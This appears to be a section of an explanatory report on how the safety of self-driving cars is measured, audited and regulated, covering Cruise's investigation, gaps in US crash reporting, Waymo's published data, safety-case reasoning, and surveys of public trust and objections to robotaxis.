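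Quinn Emanuel's investigation of Cruise shows the limits of a review that a company pays for. The firm examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but it did not interview the regulators who said Cruise had misled them. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both GM and Cruise, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The report concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Later that year, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. The firm may have judged its evidence fairly, but someone who read only its report would have thought Cruise's conduct less serious than the prosecutors did.

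### What American crash reports leave out

Federal rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles they drive, or whether a person was supervising during those miles. Of the 159 crashes that IIHS judged police-reportable, 89 involved Waymo's cars, 50 Cruise's and 10 Zoox's. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Zoox's crash rate would be more than twice the human rate of about four per million miles if its cars had driven one million miles, but only a quarter of the human rate if they had driven ten million.

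NHTSA has asked for this information before. It announced a settlement that required Cruise to report its miles, the number of cars in use and whether they had drivers. Cruise also had to summarise important software updates and list its traffic citations and observed violations. Outsiders would want the same information from every company, but NHTSA imposed these requirements on one that had already broken the rules, and that company left the robotaxi business a few months later.

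Tesla's reports are missing different information. Companies must also report certain crashes in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) counts nearly 4,000 such reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. The count alone is weak evidence about safety, since Tesla's systems probably also drive the most miles. Tesla withholds the crash description in 99.9% of its reports, and in nearly all of them it also withholds the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area.

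Tesla withholds the descriptions and software versions in its crash reports, calling them confidential business information. Outsiders therefore can't read an account of each Tesla crash and judge it, as IIHS researchers did with 736 accounts, or check whether a software update made things worse. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions, though these could conceivably help a competitor. Lambert's team at Electrek has begun matching the details Tesla does release, such as the city, time and speed, with news reports of fatal crashes. This can reveal what happened in individual cases, but it will miss crashes that no newspaper covered, so it can't replace the full reports.

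### Publishing data that others can recompute

Waymo publishes four data files that outsiders can use to recompute its results. The files list its miles in each city, the federal report number and outcome of each crash, the comparisons with human drivers, and the miles in each small area, which Waymo uses to adjust for location.

Recomputing a result checks the arithmetic and the choices made in the analysis, but not the underlying data. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 20%, everyone who used its files would repeat the error. The true injury rate would be 0.81 per million miles instead of 0.67, and the reduction compared with human drivers would be about 79% instead of 82%. Waymo would still be much safer than human drivers, but a company that made the same error and claimed to be 10% safer would actually be less safe. An auditor could check the mileage by comparing the odometers of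 randomly chosen cars with the company's total.

### Announcing the analysis in advance

Medical researchers often register a trial's main outcome before they collect the data, so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterwards. Self-driving car companies face the same temptation. If a company's cars are exactly as safe as human drivers and it runs 20 independent comparisons, for different cities and types of crash, there is a 64% chance that at least one will make the cars look safer at the usual 5% significance level.

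A developer could file a plan with a regulator specifying the software, the roads, the outcome, the human benchmark, the date of the analysis and the result that would count against the claim. This would add little support for Waymo's overall injury result, which is far too strong to come from choosing favorable comparisons. It would matter more for a new city or a single software release, where the differences are smaller.

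The plan has to cover miles that the cars have not yet driven, because a developer that has already seen the results can write the plan to match them. The plan also can't include harms that nobody has thought of. If Waymo had registered a plan in the summer of 2025 to compare injury crashes, its cars could have passed stopped school buses all autumn without affecting the result.

### Auditors and outside testers

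Buyers of ordinary cars can look up crash-test ratings from organisations that don't make cars. Liu and colleagues note that nobody runs a comparable, systematic programme to test how automated cars behave in traffic, and that companies have disclosed little about their test procedures. Liu and colleagues' staged tests, which need no access to the software, could form part of such a programme.

An auditor can see logs and internal failures that an outside tester cannot, but usually only at the company's invitation. The company then chooses the auditor, defines the scope and may decide what to publish. Quinn Emanuel, for example, had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and documents, but its assignment excluded the safety of the cars. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, charge the industry for the audit and require the scope to be published with the findings.

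Even an independent audit may only establish that a company followed its own procedures. Its findings also go out of date quickly when the software changes every few weeks. The auditor would have to check the company's process for approving new releases, then return without much notice to see whether the company follows it.

### Taking apart one claim in a safety case

UL 4600, a standard for assessing the safety cases of automated vehicles, specifies what a developer's argument must address but sets no maximum crash rate. The developer makes a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

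Take the claim that a car will not pass a school bus that has stopped for children. A simplified version of the argument might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its flashing lights | Recordings of buses in rain, low sun and darkness | Few recordings contain a bus half hidden by traffic |
| It stops and waits until the bus has finished | 300 staged encounters without a failure | The staged buses all stop in the same way |
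| New software has not changed this | The same tests, repeated for every release | Engineers have tuned the software to the tests |
| The company would notice a failure on the road | Complaints from school districts and footage from buses | Many buses have no camera |

The 300 random encounters without a failure in the second row still allow a true failure rate of up to 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses every school day would illegally pass about ten of them each day. The whole argument is also less certain than each of the four smaller claims it depends on. If each claim had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 81%.

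Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, can affect every row. The people who write the case usually think the car is safe. They may choose recordings that it handles well, blame a failed run on the test equipment, or stop testing once they have enough successes. They may also misread a success. For example, a successful test of the Waymo feature behind the school-bus fault could have looked like good evidence that the car was safe around buses.

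One precaution is to have someone else fill in the last column before the developer collects the evidence, and to reward them for finding faults. The developer should also write down beforehand which test result would make it abandon the claim. Neither step helps outsiders much if they can't read the finished case. The developer may have good reasons to remove some details, but it can still publish the claims, the kind of evidence behind each and the objections it considered.

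### What authorities require before and after deployment

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be legally classed as self-driving only if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". The Department for Transport's draft safety principles will help ministers decide whether a vehicle passes. The law firm CMS counts ten principles in the draft, on which consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

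The principles will also guide a yearly evaluation of each fleet's performance, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). The government expects the full system to be ready by late 2027 and still has to consult on how authorisation will work. A yearly evaluation is a useful check on crash rates, but it is too slow to catch faults introduced by a software update, such as Waymo's school-bus fault.

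The UN regulation of June 2026 likewise requires manufacturers to show before approval that their systems are safe enough. It does not bind the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. US federal regulators mostly act after deployment, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. In July 2026 the president of IIHS said the federal data were still not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

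California requires companies to get permits before they test or deploy automated cars on its roads. Its 2026 rules also provide for monthly reports and police notices. The state can restrict a company quickly, as when it suspended Cruise in 2023 and barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. In both cases it acted on particular incidents without waiting for a crash rate to rise.

Britain plans to check vehicles before and after deployment. The American system depends more on checks after deployment, so the missing mileage and withheld descriptions are a bigger problem there.

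### How many people trust the cars?

In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving car. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that the figure was 9% a year earlier and that six in ten drivers were still afraid. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, AAA surveyed 888 adults and the margin of error was 4.4 percentage points, so some or all of the rise could be chance. The figure was 15% in 2022.

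Larger surveys in early 2026, which worded their questions differently, found somewhat more acceptance. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* reports that 23% of 5,119 adults said they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in a driverless car, and 71% said they would not. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports that 25% of 8,567 adults would be comfortable riding in one alone.

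MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most residents of Los Angeles County, where the cars already operate, remain sceptical of their safety. Only 5% of the 1,280 people surveyed had recently used one. Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

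The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) followed opinion over a longer period. Trust in driver assistance rose, while trust in Level 4 and Level 5 cars to prevent crashes fell. Malfunction was the most common worry, and 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about it in a Level 5 car. But Level 5 cars don't exist, and the survey's robotaxi questions described a car that could drive itself anywhere at any time. The answers are about that idea, and people may think differently of a Waymo in Phoenix.

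### How much safer must a machine be?

People seem to demand more safety from self-driving cars than from human drivers. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, reports a survey experiment in which 499 people judged whether different levels of traffic risk were acceptable. Some judged the risk from human drivers, and others judged the same risk from self-driving cars. From the difference, the researchers estimated that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four or five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the participants hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

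Waymo would already meet the lower demand if it applied to injury crashes, since its cars have 82% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe. The higher demand is practically impossible to verify for deaths, because a fleet would have to drive about 29 billion miles without a death to show that its death rate was a hundredth of the human rate.

People's answers about imagined risks may not predict what they will accept once the cars are on their streets. Still, the experiment suggests that few people would be satisfied if a developer proved, after billions of miles, that its cars were as safe as human drivers. Regulators could reasonably permit such cars anyway, but they should expect the debate to continue.

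### Do statistics or rides change minds?

These surveys don't show how much crash statistics persuade people. Trust in highly automated cars fell between 2019 and 2025 even as Waymo published increasingly favourable results. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suspects that news of robotaxis passing school buses and driving through police scenes contributed. But most people have probably never looked at Waymo's figures, so the fall in trust doesn't show that people who see the figures are unpersuaded. Testing this properly would require showing the figures to randomly chosen people and comparing their opinions with everyone else's.

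A single incident can reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares, or a company that leaves things out of its reports, and the Cruise crash revealed both. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state safety offices, thinks the public pays too much attention to single incidents. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), its chief executive argues for judging the cars by data from millions of miles instead of a viral video. This is right only about crash rates, which one incident barely changes.

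Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who had not, and Pew found a similar gap. Riding in one seems to persuade people more than statistics do, but people who already like the idea are more likely to take a ride, which could explain some of the gap.

This alone could explain the whole difference. Of every 1,000 adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey, about 70 had ridden in a self-driving car and 250 were comfortable with the idea:

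| | Had ridden | Had not ridden | Share who had ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| Not comfortable | 20 | 730 | 2.7% |

The survey would give these results even if no one had changed their mind, as long as comfortable people were seven or eight times as likely to try a ride. Rides probably do reassure some people, but to find out how many, researchers would have to offer free rides to a random half of a group and question both halves afterwards. However many they reassure, an uneventful trip is very weak evidence of safety, because a car that had injury crashes at ten times the human rate would still complete more than 99.9% of ten-mile trips without an injury crash.

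### Objections that better evidence cannot answer

Better data could resolve some doubts, though it might confirm the worry. A parent may worry about school buses, a cyclist about being hit at dusk, and an insurer about snow. Other people accept that the cars are safe, or will be, and still object. In YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners were uncomfortable with the cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

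One such objection is that pedestrians, unlike passengers, have not consented to encountering robotaxis. Three-quarters of the Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI, and people who had ridden in a self-driving car were about as likely to think so as those who hadn't. Crash data can help a city decide whether it wants the cars, but they can't replace that decision or settle whether the city, the state or the national government should make it.

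Blame depends partly on evidence. In the Cruise crash, video showed that the Nissan hit the woman first and that the Cruise car dragged her. The police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault. No recording could determine how much a company owes someone when its software worsens an injury that another driver caused, because that is a legal question. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans in a June 2026 poll supported the idea of self-driving cars but wanted companies to be more accountable for them.

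Better safety evidence could make matters worse for taxi drivers, because it would help robotaxis expand and take more of their work. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) covers job losses and a fair transition for the trade separately from road danger. Possible responses to the job losses include retraining, compensation or a slower introduction of robotaxis, none of which depends on the crash rate.

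People often hold several of these objections at once, and may talk about safety because regulators are most likely to listen to that. To separate the objections, one can simply ask what result would change the person's mind. If a resident wants to see two winters without a serious injury on local streets, a company can collect that evidence. If no result would be enough, the company and the city need to discuss consent, liability or jobs directly.
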